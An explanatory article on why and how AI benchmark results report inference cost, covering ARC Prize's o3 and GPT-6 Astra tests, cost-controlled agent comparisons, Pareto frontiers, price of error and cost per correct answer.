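# Reporting inference cost alongside AI benchmark scores

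## How OpenAI's o3 results made cost part of the score

Researchers and companies compare AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The result is usually the percentage of tasks a system got right. Since late 2024, some of the organisations that run benchmarks have also published the cost of running the system on the test.

Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model to produce answers, as opposed to training it. It became worth reporting when developers released reasoning models, which write out long stretches of working before they answer. The FAR.AI talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes how these models do better on many tasks the more one spends on running them. A high score may then come from a better model or from more spending, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

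People who want the cost published have different reasons, which they often don't distinguish. Some want fair comparisons between systems that spent different amounts. Others want better forecasts of what AI will soon do cheaply. Still others hold that efficiency is part of intelligence, so a score without a cost is incomplete. Only this last reason depends on a theory of intelligence. The organisation behind the best-known cost rule has cited both this reason and the differences in what systems spend.

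### Tokens, samples and coloured grids

Providers bill for the use of a model by the token, a unit of text that is often a piece of a word. Two common ways to make a model use more tokens on a task are to raise its reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, and to take more samples. A sample is one complete attempt at the task, and a tester can combine many samples into one answer, for example by submitting the most common answer. The model also runs within a harness, the software that gives it the task, stores its notes and passes on its actions.

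The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark that drew public attention to inference cost, in 2019. It has 800 puzzles, according to ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded and that now runs the benchmark. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024), by the software developer Simon Willison, describes a puzzle in which the solver has to draw a line between single blue squares and turn blue any rectangle that the line crosses.

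Most people find these puzzles easy. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Language models did very poorly on them for years. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and its successor GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024.

Before o3 existed, ARC Prize had already set a $10,000 limit on the cost of a run when it opened a public leaderboard in June 2024. Its announcement, *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, explains that without compute limits, a programmer with a data centre could solve the puzzles by brute force, searching through possible programs until one fitted the examples. At that stage, cost determined only whether a run was eligible, and the leaderboard ranked entries by score.

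### The test of December 2024

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, and ARC Prize published its tests of an early version, which it now calls o3-preview. Chollet reported the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The main test used the Semi-Private set, 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps off the internet. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the set twice, with very different numbers of samples.

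| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens in all | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Estimated cost in all | $2,680 | $456,000 |
| Estimated cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Minutes per task | 1.3 | 13.8 |

Token counts are a firmer basis for comparing the two runs than the dollar figures, which are estimates that ARC Prize has revised more than once. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per attempt (total tokens divided by samples), so the larger run used more tokens because o3-preview made more attempts, not because it reasoned longer in each one.

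The larger run used about 170 times the tokens and scored 11.8 points higher. Since 170 times is a little over two tenfold increases, the score rose roughly 5 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. ARC Prize also tested o3 on 400 public puzzles, where the score rose from 82.8% to 91.5% with about 86 times the tokens, or 4.5 points per tenfold increase. The two sets agree fairly well, but each figure is an average between only two runs, and the gains must shrink at some point because no score can exceed 100%.

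The return looks worse in dollars. The 11.8-point gain on the Semi-Private set is about a dozen more puzzles solved, and at current estimates each took around $38,000 in extra spending. The smaller run cost about $35 for each puzzle it solved. ARC Prize had paid people to do the tasks, and knew that a person would cost roughly $5 per task. Chollet expected the gap to close quickly, and it narrowed a great deal. A year later, ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per task, a result Willison relayed.

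The smaller run cost less than the $10,000 limit and took first place on the public leaderboard. The larger one, at the current estimate, cost more than 45 times the limit. ARC Prize published both scores. Leaving out the larger run would have hidden the most striking result of the day, and printing its 87.5% alone would have hidden how OpenAI got it. The pricing of o3 was still undecided, so ARC Prize reported that the larger run used roughly 172 times the compute of the smaller one, in a note that Willison quoted the same day, and the dollar estimate came later. ARC Prize also wrote that efficiency was "now a required metric" in reports of performance, because inference budgets now varied so much. It offered total cost and cost per task as a first proxy, but left open which measure would track efficiency best.

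ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, in March 2025 and said on its *ARC-AGI-2* page that all ARC-AGI reporting would from then on include an efficiency figure. It started with cost because cost allows the most direct comparison between people and machines. On 5 June 2025, in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, it called for the same reporting on other organisations' benchmarks. It argued that developers can "buy" accuracy, so every published result should include both accuracy and cost: "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science." Sayash Kapoor and colleagues had already argued for cost-controlled evaluation of AI agents earlier in 2024.

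### How far money explains a score

The charge that developers can buy accuracy is based on the premises that spending more on inference can raise a system's score and that the amount spent differs between systems on a leaderboard. If both are true, a gap between two scores may reflect a difference in spending, and a reader who sees only the scores cannot rule that out.

The cost of running a benchmark varies widely between models. In its June 2025 comparison on ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize listed costs from $0.002 per task for GPT-4.1-Nano to $4.16 for o3-pro, a roughly two-thousandfold difference. That range excludes o3-preview, which cost far more.

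The two runs of o3-preview are the clearest evidence that spending can raise scores, because ARC Prize tested the same model on the same puzzles and changed the number of samples. An older result is harder to interpret. Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write and refine many small Python programs for each puzzle, then submitted the most promising. This scored 43% on the semi-private puzzles, where ARC Prize measured 5% for GPT-4o with minimal prompting. Generating many programs costs more than asking once, but Greenblatt also supplied a method, and we can't tell from the result how much of the gain came from the method and how much from the extra inference.

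Spending more sometimes doesn't improve the score. In the June 2025 comparison, o3-pro cost about eight times as much per task as o3, with both at high reasoning effort, and scored slightly lower, 59.3% against 60.8%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that on puzzles o3 solved at both medium and high effort, the high setting consistently used more tokens to reach the same answer.

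When a model's answer is chosen by vote, more samples help on some puzzles and not on others. OpenAI has not explained how it combined o3-preview's samples, though ARC Prize gives the test as an example of a technique that chooses an answer by vote or consensus. Suppose a model finds the right answer to a puzzle in 10% of its attempts, and each wrong answer comes up at most 5% of the time. In six samples, the right answer appears twice or more only about 11% of the time, so a vote will usually miss it. In 1,024 samples, it should appear about 100 times, against 50 or so for the most popular wrong answer, so it almost certainly wins. But if one wrong answer is more common than the right one, more samples make the vote more reliably wrong. Under a simple vote, spending more on samples therefore helps when the model already favours the right answer slightly, but not when it hardly ever reaches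 that answer.

Sceptics complained at once that the results came from brute force. In the forum discussion under *o3*, a post about OpenAI's announcement, one reader took the thousands of dollars per task as a sign of brute force at extreme scale. A later commenter repeated a rumour that OpenAI had taken the most frequent of about a thousand answers, and inferred that any single attempt must have had a fairly low chance of being right on the puzzles that o3-preview solved only in the larger run. That seems true of those last dozen puzzles, but it does not fit the other 75 or so, which took six samples each.

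Chollet rejected the brute-force reading, saying, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." ARC Prize's evidence was the history of the benchmark, on which GPT-4 scored near zero and years of building larger models had raised scores very little. Nobody seems to have tested the claim by running GPT-4 with o3-preview's budget. The voting example makes it plausible, since a model that almost never finds the right answer gains little from another thousand tries. Greenblatt's 43% complicates it, because GPT-4o, a model from the same family, did much better with a search built around it than it did alone, although the result was still more than 30 points below o3-preview's cheaper run.

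Chollet's point is compatible with reporting cost. Higher spending explains o3's rise from 75.7% to 87.5%, because almost nothing else changed. It probably explains only part of the much larger rise from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7%, and even that comparison is uneven, since $26 per task is a lot to pay for a grid puzzle.

Reporting cost also doesn't account for other differences between models. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, with less compute available at inference and no direct training on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize measured its score at 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. Because several things changed at once, no one can say how much of the drop from o3-preview's score came from using less compute at inference.

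### Efficiency as part of intelligence

Fair comparison is a reason to report cost on any benchmark, but ARC Prize has a further reason, which comes from Chollet's definition of intelligence. Chollet's 2019 paper, as quoted on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* page, defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had with the task and how far it had to generalise. By this definition, a system that learns a new skill from three examples is more intelligent than one that needs three million, even if both end up equally good. Artificial general intelligence is then a system that learns as efficiently as people do.

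ARC Prize acknowledges that brute-force search would eventually solve its puzzles, given unlimited time and resources, but denies that this would be intelligence. By that standard, two systems with the same score but very different costs have performed differently on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

Cost per task, however, measures how cheaply a system uses its skills during the test, while Chollet's definition concerns how efficiently it acquires them from its prior knowledge and experience. A developer could train a model on an enormous number of similar puzzles and end up with one that solves new ones for a few cents. The model would look efficient on a plot of score against cost, but by Chollet's definition it would have learned very inefficiently. ARC Prize warns that unlimited training data lets developers "buy" skill, and inference cost does not account for that. The *ARC-AGI-2*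 page avoids this problem by referring to the efficiency with which a system acquires and deploys its capabilities, which is broader than Chollet's definition.

ARC Prize now measures actions separately from cost. Its newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules the player must discover, and it counts actions because a player who needs fewer moves has needed less experience. In one run described in ARC Prize's 2026 report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model took fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. That run scored 98.6% and cost $17,332. The same model at the same reasoning effort scored only 62.7% and cost more, $26,098, with a simpler harness (the software around the model) that let it keep only the notes it chose to write down.

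People who reject Chollet's definition of intelligence can still want to know the cost. A company choosing a model, or a researcher who thinks intelligence simply means getting answers right, has no reason to care how efficiently a system acquires its skills. Both would still want to know that the scores of 75.7% and 87.5% came from the same model.

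## Comparing systems on score and cost together

Five months before OpenAI announced o3, *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argued that testers should control for cost whenever they compare AI agents, so that the comparison is fair. An agent here is a system that calls a language model repeatedly and acts on its output, for example by running the code it writes.

A language model can give a different answer each time it gets the same question. Developers can sample many answers and take a vote. If they have a way to check answers, such as running a program on test cases, they can also keep asking until one passes. With retries, the accuracy of AlphaCode, a code-writing system from Google DeepMind, rose on programming problems from close to 0% to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million.

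A leaderboard that shows only accuracy rewards this kind of retrying, so Kapoor and colleagues wanted evaluations to control for cost, even for researchers who don't care about money and only want to find good designs.

Two months earlier, Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan had limited the argument to agents in *AI leaderboards are no longer useful*. They thought leaderboards of plain models had more serious problems. That was reasonable at the time, but reasoning models have since made the distinction hard to keep, because one call to such a model can be cheap or expensive depending on its reasoning effort.

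### Complex agents against simple retrying

To test their argument, Kapoor and colleagues used HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. Each problem comes with a few example tests, and the benchmark grades the final program on separate tests. The researchers chose three agents with some of the highest reported scores. All three run the model's code on the example tests but respond differently when it fails. LDB tries to debug the code, LATS explores alternative versions of it, and Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before trying again.

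Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with three much simpler methods:

- **Retry** asks the same model again, up to five times in all, until the code passes the example tests.
- **Warming** does the same but raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random, from 0 to 0.5 over the five attempts.
- **Escalation** starts with a small, cheap model and moves up through three more expensive ones, ending with GPT-4, each time the code fails.

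They ran every system five times and reported the averages. Retry, warming, Reflexion and LATS all used GPT-4 here.

| System | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
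| LDB (GPT-4 does both) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best version of LDB at well under half the cost. The 0.1-point gap between them is not meaningful, since the results of both varied by more than that from run to run. LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and scored five points lower, slightly below GPT-4 without an agent. The pattern held when the team repeated the experiment with older versions of the models.

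A weak comparison had made one of the agents, LDB, look better than it was. Its developers reported 95.1% for their best version and 75.0% for GPT-4 alone, a gain of 20 points. Kapoor and colleagues ran both and found no gain, measuring 88.9% for LDB and 89.6% for GPT-4 alone.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the published scores gave no good evidence for the complex designs, because nobody had tried spending the same money on plain retrying. Planning and debugging may still be useful. HumanEval's problems are fairly easy, and some were probably in the models' training data, which would make the simple methods look better than they are. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether complex agents do better on harder programming work.

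Retrying also has limits. Escalation scored lower than GPT-4 alone, even though its last step is GPT-4, because code from the cheaper models sometimes passed the example tests and then failed the real ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines this problem, which affects any check that lets some wrong answers through.

If a check passes some wrong answers, retrying can raise accuracy only up to a limit, however large the budget. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and is wrong but passes the check with probability f. If right answers always pass and the attempts are independent, a developer who retries until an answer passes will end up with a right one with probability p/(p + f). With p at 10% and f at 5%, that is 67%. On a harder problem, with p at 1% and the same f, it is only 17%.

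### Cutting the cost and keeping the accuracy

Once developers measure cost, they can also try to reduce it. Kapoor and colleagues showed this on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They scored each system on whether it found all the right documents. They started with DSPy, a programming framework that improves a prompt by adding worked examples. By default DSPy adds up to eight, and the user pays for those extra tokens on every question.

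The team changed DSPy so that it searched for both high accuracy and short examples. The search varied the temperature, the number and choice of examples, and whether the prompt included formatting instructions. With GPT-3.5, this cut the running cost by 53%, from about 38 cents per hundred questions to 17. Accuracy was 50.9%, compared with 49.5% and 47.0% for DSPy's two standard methods. With the open model Llama-3-70B, it cut the cost by 41%. Accuracy was a point or two lower than with the standard methods, a difference small enough to be noise on 200 test questions.

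The search itself cost $2.71 for GPT-3.5 and $3.84 for Llama. It paid for itself after roughly 1,300 questions, compared with the standard method that is cheapest to set up. A leaderboard that reported only accuracy would have shown no progress.

### The Pareto frontier

When one system scores higher and another costs less, score and cost alone don't determine which ranks first. Readers can still rule out any system that another *dominates*. One system dominates another if it scores higher without costing more, or costs less without scoring lower. The Pareto frontier is the set of systems that no other system dominates.

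ARC Prize's June 2025 results on ARC-AGI-1 make a good historical example. These are six of the fourteen systems it listed:

| System | Score | Cost per task | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview (low) | 75.7% | $200 | Yes |
| o3 (high) | 60.8% | $0.50 | Yes |
| o3-pro (high) | 59.3% | $4.16 | No: o3 dominates it |
| o4-mini (high) | 58.7% | $0.406 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking 16k) | 40% | $0.366 | Yes |
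| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Preview) | 33.3% | $0.037 | Yes |

o3 beat o3-pro on both counts, so on these results nobody had a reason to choose o3-pro for this kind of task. The difference in score was only a puzzle or two in a hundred and could easily have gone the other way on another run. The difference in cost could not. o4-mini scored lower than o3-pro but stays on the frontier, because every system that beat its score cost more. The $200 for o3-preview was ARC Prize's estimate at the time and is now far lower, but o3-preview had the highest score in the table, so it would be on the frontier at any price.

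A system can be on the frontier and still perform poorly. The cheapest system is always on the frontier unless another costs the same and scores higher. In ARC Prize's full table, that system was GPT-4.1-Nano, which solved no tasks at a cost of $0.002 per task.

Kapoor and colleagues use a stricter version of the frontier, which also rules out any system that a mixture of two others can beat. Suppose a user randomly sends 89% of tasks to o4-mini and the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average cost is about $0.366 per task, the same as for Claude Sonnet 4, but the expected score is 56%, compared with Claude Sonnet 4's 40%. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore drops off the stricter frontier, while o4-mini stays on it.

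### What an extra point is worth

The frontier can't tell anyone whether to choose o3 or o4-mini. o3 scored 2.1 points higher and cost 9.4 cents more per task, and whether that is a good deal depends on what a wrong answer costs the user. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, call this missing number the price of error: the amount a user would pay to avoid one mistake. If speed doesn't matter, the full expected cost of a task is then

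cost per task + (price of error × error rate),

and the best system is the one with the lowest total.

Two systems tie when the price of error equals the difference in their costs divided by the difference in their error rates. For o3 and o4-mini, that is $0.094 / 0.021, or about $4.50, so o3 is the better choice for a user who loses more than that from each wrong answer. Among the six systems in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash is the best choice when a mistake costs less than about $1.45, then o4-mini up to $4.50, then o3. o3-preview is worth its $200 only when a mistake costs more than about $1,340. Claude Sonnet 4 is not the best choice at any price of error, which also explains why the mixture beats it.

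Zellinger and Thomson conclude that people who automate meaningful work should usually use the most powerful model available and not worry much about inference cost, because the price of error in most such work is high enough to justify the expense. On difficult questions from the MATH benchmark, they found that reasoning models were the more economical choice once a mistake cost more than one cent, provided that the user didn't mind waiting. When they priced waiting at $10 per minute, the threshold rose to $10. For medical diagnosis, they used malpractice payouts to estimate a price of error of $333, which leaves out harm to patients that never leads to a payout.

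That advice is sound when paying more gets a more accurate system. The o3-pro result shows that it sometimes doesn't, and a buyer can find that out only if someone has published both the score and the cost. Errors also do much less harm if a person checks the answer before using it.

### Studying a model and choosing a system

Dollar costs are awkward for science because prices change, so the same test costs a different amount a year later, and a large company may charge less because of its scale. Kapoor and colleagues accept these objections for what they call model evaluation, in which researchers want to know which changes to a model's design or training data improve it. These researchers need to hold some resource fixed, but training compute will usually serve them better than dollars.

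Downstream evaluation, Kapoor and colleagues' term for choosing a system to use in a product, is different because the buyer will pay in dollars. If prices fall, the buyer wants the comparison to change too. Substitutes for price can mislead. The French company Mistral promoted its Mixtral models with a chart of accuracy against active parameters, the parameters a model uses to process each token. On that chart, Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but the hosting company Anyscale charged twice as much for it. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing token counts beside the dollar figures so readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

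A benchmark can be useful to researchers and still mislead buyers. NovelQA tests whether models can answer questions about whole novels, and it gives models all the questions about a novel at once. Kapoor and colleagues ran it in two ways. In one, GPT-4 read the entire novel, and in the other, it read only ten short passages that a search tool picked for each question. Accuracy was nearly identical, at 67.8% with the entire novel and 67.9% with search, but the first method cost $99.80 and the second $52.80. A buyer would conclude from these results that search cuts the cost roughly in half.

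Readers of novels, though, usually ask one question at a time. GPT-4 then has to process the whole book again for each question, which costs about $1.12, more than twenty times the search method's cost of about 5 cents. The difference looks much smaller on the benchmark because the cost of reading each book is spread over many questions. The benchmark's designers had no reason to avoid this, since they wanted to test how well models handle long texts.

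One remedy is to measure cost on real users' tasks. Arena, which ranks agents using sessions with real users, added cost per task and a Pareto view to its leaderboard in 2026. It counts at most the first three tasks of each session. Later tasks cost more because the model has to process more earlier text, so without the limit a model would look expensive just because people kept using it.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

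In July 2024 the Princeton group wrote in *New paper*, a summary of its argument, that Pareto curves were becoming more common in agent evaluations. The group then built a leaderboard around them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 rollouts, each a single agent's attempt at one task, across nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The rollouts cost about $40,000 in total, or just under $2 each.

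The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on it in seven. On average, fewer than a third of the models tested on a benchmark were on the frontier, so comparing score and cost together ruled out most of them.

The choice of harness also mattered. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude Sonnet 4 in one harness cost $1,577 and scored about two points lower than GPT-5 in another, which cost $171. On *HAL*, the Princeton SAgE team's live leaderboard, the cost ratio is even larger for two systems tested on the science-coding benchmark SciCode. Both scored 9.2%, but o3 with a tool-using harness cost $111.11 and o4-mini with a single prompt cost $1.74.

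Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning effort improves accuracy. They compared higher and lower settings of four models in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of the 36, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. In their abstract, they describe higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is a stronger claim because the 21 include ties.

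The result is weaker evidence against reasoning than it sounds. The team could afford only one run of most combinations, so some of the differences must be due to chance. For Anthropic's models, "high" effort also meant a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens, while o3-preview had used about 56,000 tokens per attempt. The experiment shows that a buyer can't assume a higher setting will be worth the extra cost, and that two products' "high" settings may involve very different amounts of reasoning.

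The frontier also depends on the unit of cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it in three of eight benchmarks when the team counted tokens, but in only one when it counted dollars, because Anthropic charged far more per token than most of its competitors. Results in dollars can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI, for example, had cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release.

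## What a cost-per-task figure measures and what it leaves out

A cost-per-task figure can change long after a test is over, even if nobody runs the system again. In its simplest form, it is

cost per task = (tokens used × price per token) / number of tasks.

The price is normally the list price, which is the provider's published rate per million tokens. o3-preview had no list price because OpenAI never released that version, so ARC Prize used the prices of other OpenAI models. Each time it switched to a different model's prices, the reported cost of the December 2024 runs changed.

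### One run at three prices

The smaller run of o3-preview used 33.5 million tokens on 100 puzzles. ARC Prize has priced those tokens in three ways:

| Estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost of the run | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | about $2,010 | about $20 |
| March 2025, at o1-pro's price | $600 | $20,100 | $201 |
| December 2025, at o3-pro's price | $80 | $2,680 | $26.80 |

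The computation was the same in every row, but at the middle price the smaller run cost twice the $10,000 limit of the leaderboard on which it had taken first place. The estimate for the larger run changed by as much, rising from about $3,400 per task to $34,000 and then falling to $4,560. ARC Prize paid people about $5 per task, so the smaller run of o3-preview appeared to cost 40 times as much as a person in the summer of 2025 and appears to cost five times as much today.

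One row of ARC Prize's table still seems to use the old price. For the six-sample run on 400 public puzzles, the table gives 111 million tokens and $66,772, or about $600 per million tokens. At $80 per million, the run would cost about $8,900, or $22 per task instead of the printed $167. The printed figures make the public puzzles look six times as expensive as the private ones, even though o3-preview used fewer tokens on them (about 278,000 per puzzle against 335,000). Readers can spot the discrepancy only because ARC Prize published the token counts.

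### Price, computation, energy and time

The simple formula leaves out parts of a real bill. Providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, and an agent may also incur charges for tools such as a search engine. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) counts both kinds of token at current prices and adds any tool charges.

Even a complete bill shows only what a customer pays, and people often use it to judge something else. Several other quantities can serve as the "cost" of a run:

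| Quantity | What it is good for | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at list price | Choosing a product to buy | Changes whenever the provider changes its prices |
| Provider's own cost | Judging whether the price can last | Providers rarely publish it |
| Tokens | Recalculating the bill at a later price | A token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model |
| Computation | Comparing how much work two methods need | Outsiders can seldom measure it for a commercial model |
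| Energy | Estimating electricity use | Leaves out hardware and staff |
| Time | Knowing how long a user will wait | Says little about how many machines were running |

The time a model takes per task can greatly understate the difference in token use between two runs. The larger o3-preview run used 170 times as many tokens as the smaller one but took only about 11 times as long per task, presumably because OpenAI ran many of the samples in parallel.

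Comparisons with people are easy to get wrong for the same reason. ARC Prize calculated the energy that a human brain uses on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of small games. At 20 watts and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 90-minute session of nine games uses $0.006 of electricity, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. Hiring a person costs far more than that. A company choosing between a model and an employee would compare the model's list price with the employee's wage. The brain's energy use is comparable to the electricity that the model's hardware consumes, not to the list price, which covers much more than electricity.

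### Cost per correct answer

A cost per task counts wrong answers as well as right ones, and a customer normally wants only the right ones. Erol and colleagues therefore divide by the success rate. If one attempt at a problem costs *C* and succeeds with probability *R*, a user who keeps trying will need 1/*R* attempts on average before one succeeds. The expected cost of a correct answer, which they call the cost-of-pass, is

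*C* / *R*.

For o3-preview, one "attempt" in this sense is the whole procedure, including all 6 or 1,024 samples and whatever method OpenAI used to combine them. The smaller run cost $26.80 / 0.757, or about $35 per correct answer. The larger run scored higher but cost $4,560 / 0.875, or about $5,200 per correct answer, almost 150 times as much.

The $35 figure is an average, so it may not buy the answer to a particular puzzle. Suppose a system charges $1 per attempt and solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10%. Its average success rate is 50%, which suggests $2 per correct answer. But a user would pay, on average, about $1.11 for a correct answer to the first problem and $10 for the second. If the system can never solve a problem, the cost is infinite. Averaging over a benchmark hides these differences, so Erol and colleagues calculate the cost for each problem separately.

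The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. This is roughly true of repeated attempts at a single problem if nothing carries over from one to the next. The assumption fails if someone applies a benchmark's average rate to retries, because a puzzle that the model failed on the first attempt is more likely to be one it can't solve at all.

A cost-per-task figure also leaves out the cost of checking answers, which can exceed the cost of running the model. For example, a model that costs 1 cent per attempt and is right 10% of the time costs 10 cents per correct answer, while one that costs 50 cents per attempt and is right 90% of the time costs 56 cents. If a person must spend $1 of working time checking each answer, the first model's cost per correct answer rises to $10.10 and the second's to $1.67.

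Erol and colleagues used their measure to compare ten models released up to early 2025 and found that models with more expensive tokens were often cheaper on hard problems. For each problem, they took whichever was cheaper, the model or a human expert, so that the cost was never infinite. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the average problem cost $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and an expert available, and $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini and an expert available. GPT-4o mini cost less than $1 per million tokens, so nearly all of the $14.67 must have been the expert's pay. On two-digit addition, for which any of these models is good enough, o3-mini cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini.

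They also tested whether taking several samples and choosing the most common answer was worth the extra cost. It rarely was, because accuracy improved too little.

### GPT-6 Astra: more reasoning for less money

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. These are the results for the four highest levels of reasoning effort, with the cost of each whole run:

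| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

With the Standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort raised the score by 24 points and cut the cost by 46%. ARC Prize attributes the lower cost to Astra finishing games in fewer actions when it reasoned more, which meant fewer calls to the model. Suppose a model uses 2,000 tokens per move at medium effort and needs 500 moves, for a total of a million tokens. If it uses 4,000 tokens per move at maximum effort but needs only 120 moves, the total is 480,000.

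On ARC Prize's older grid puzzles, by contrast, o3 used more tokens at high effort to reach the same answers. When a model answers a puzzle in one go, extra reasoning can't save later moves. Higher effort may still be cheaper in some cases. The startup Poetiq, whose results appear in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), guessed that its own system probably cost less per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle with GPT-5.2 on the extra-high setting than on high, because the model reached correct answers sooner.

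The harness made an even larger difference than the effort setting. At maximum effort, Astra scored 36 points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness, and cost a third less. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

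Some of the saving could have come from failing less often, since a stuck model can keep making expensive moves. ARC Prize therefore also compared the 167 cases in which Astra solved the same game at the same effort level with both harnesses. The adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. So the adapter saved money on successful games too, although the comparison included only games that Astra could solve with the weaker harness.

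OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a likely reason, based on tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

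ARC Prize still has good reason to use the generic Standard harness, because it makes models' weaknesses easier to see and comparisons between companies fairer. A buyer who will use the provider's own software has more reason to look at the adapter results. In both sets of results, the cost is for GPT-6 Astra running in a particular harness, not for the model alone.

Readers can easily confuse the two. A widely repeated comparison gave Astra 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, but Constantin found that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels.

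The gap between adapter and Standard harness scores remained in the results ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%. Faisal gives no costs for these runs, so we can't tell from this account whether the adapter was still cheaper.

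### Why ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

ARC-AGI-3 percentages measure how efficiently an agent plays, not the share of games it solves. The official measure, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 100% means that the agent finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games.

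Dividing Astra's cost by its score does not give a cost per correct answer, because a score of 62.7% could come from finishing most levels with too many moves or from finishing fewer levels very efficiently.

Counting actions has some advantages over counting dollars. A move is the same unit for a person and a machine, and the count doesn't change when prices do. The number of actions also reflects how much experience a player needed, which suits the aim stated in ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), of measuring how efficiently an agent adapts to new tasks.

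An action count leaves out the computation between moves. In Zeng and colleagues' harness, a model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and plans inside it. Moves the model tries out in the program don't count as actions, but the tokens still cost money. An agent can therefore look very efficient by action count while using a great deal of computation, which only a separate cost figure would reveal.

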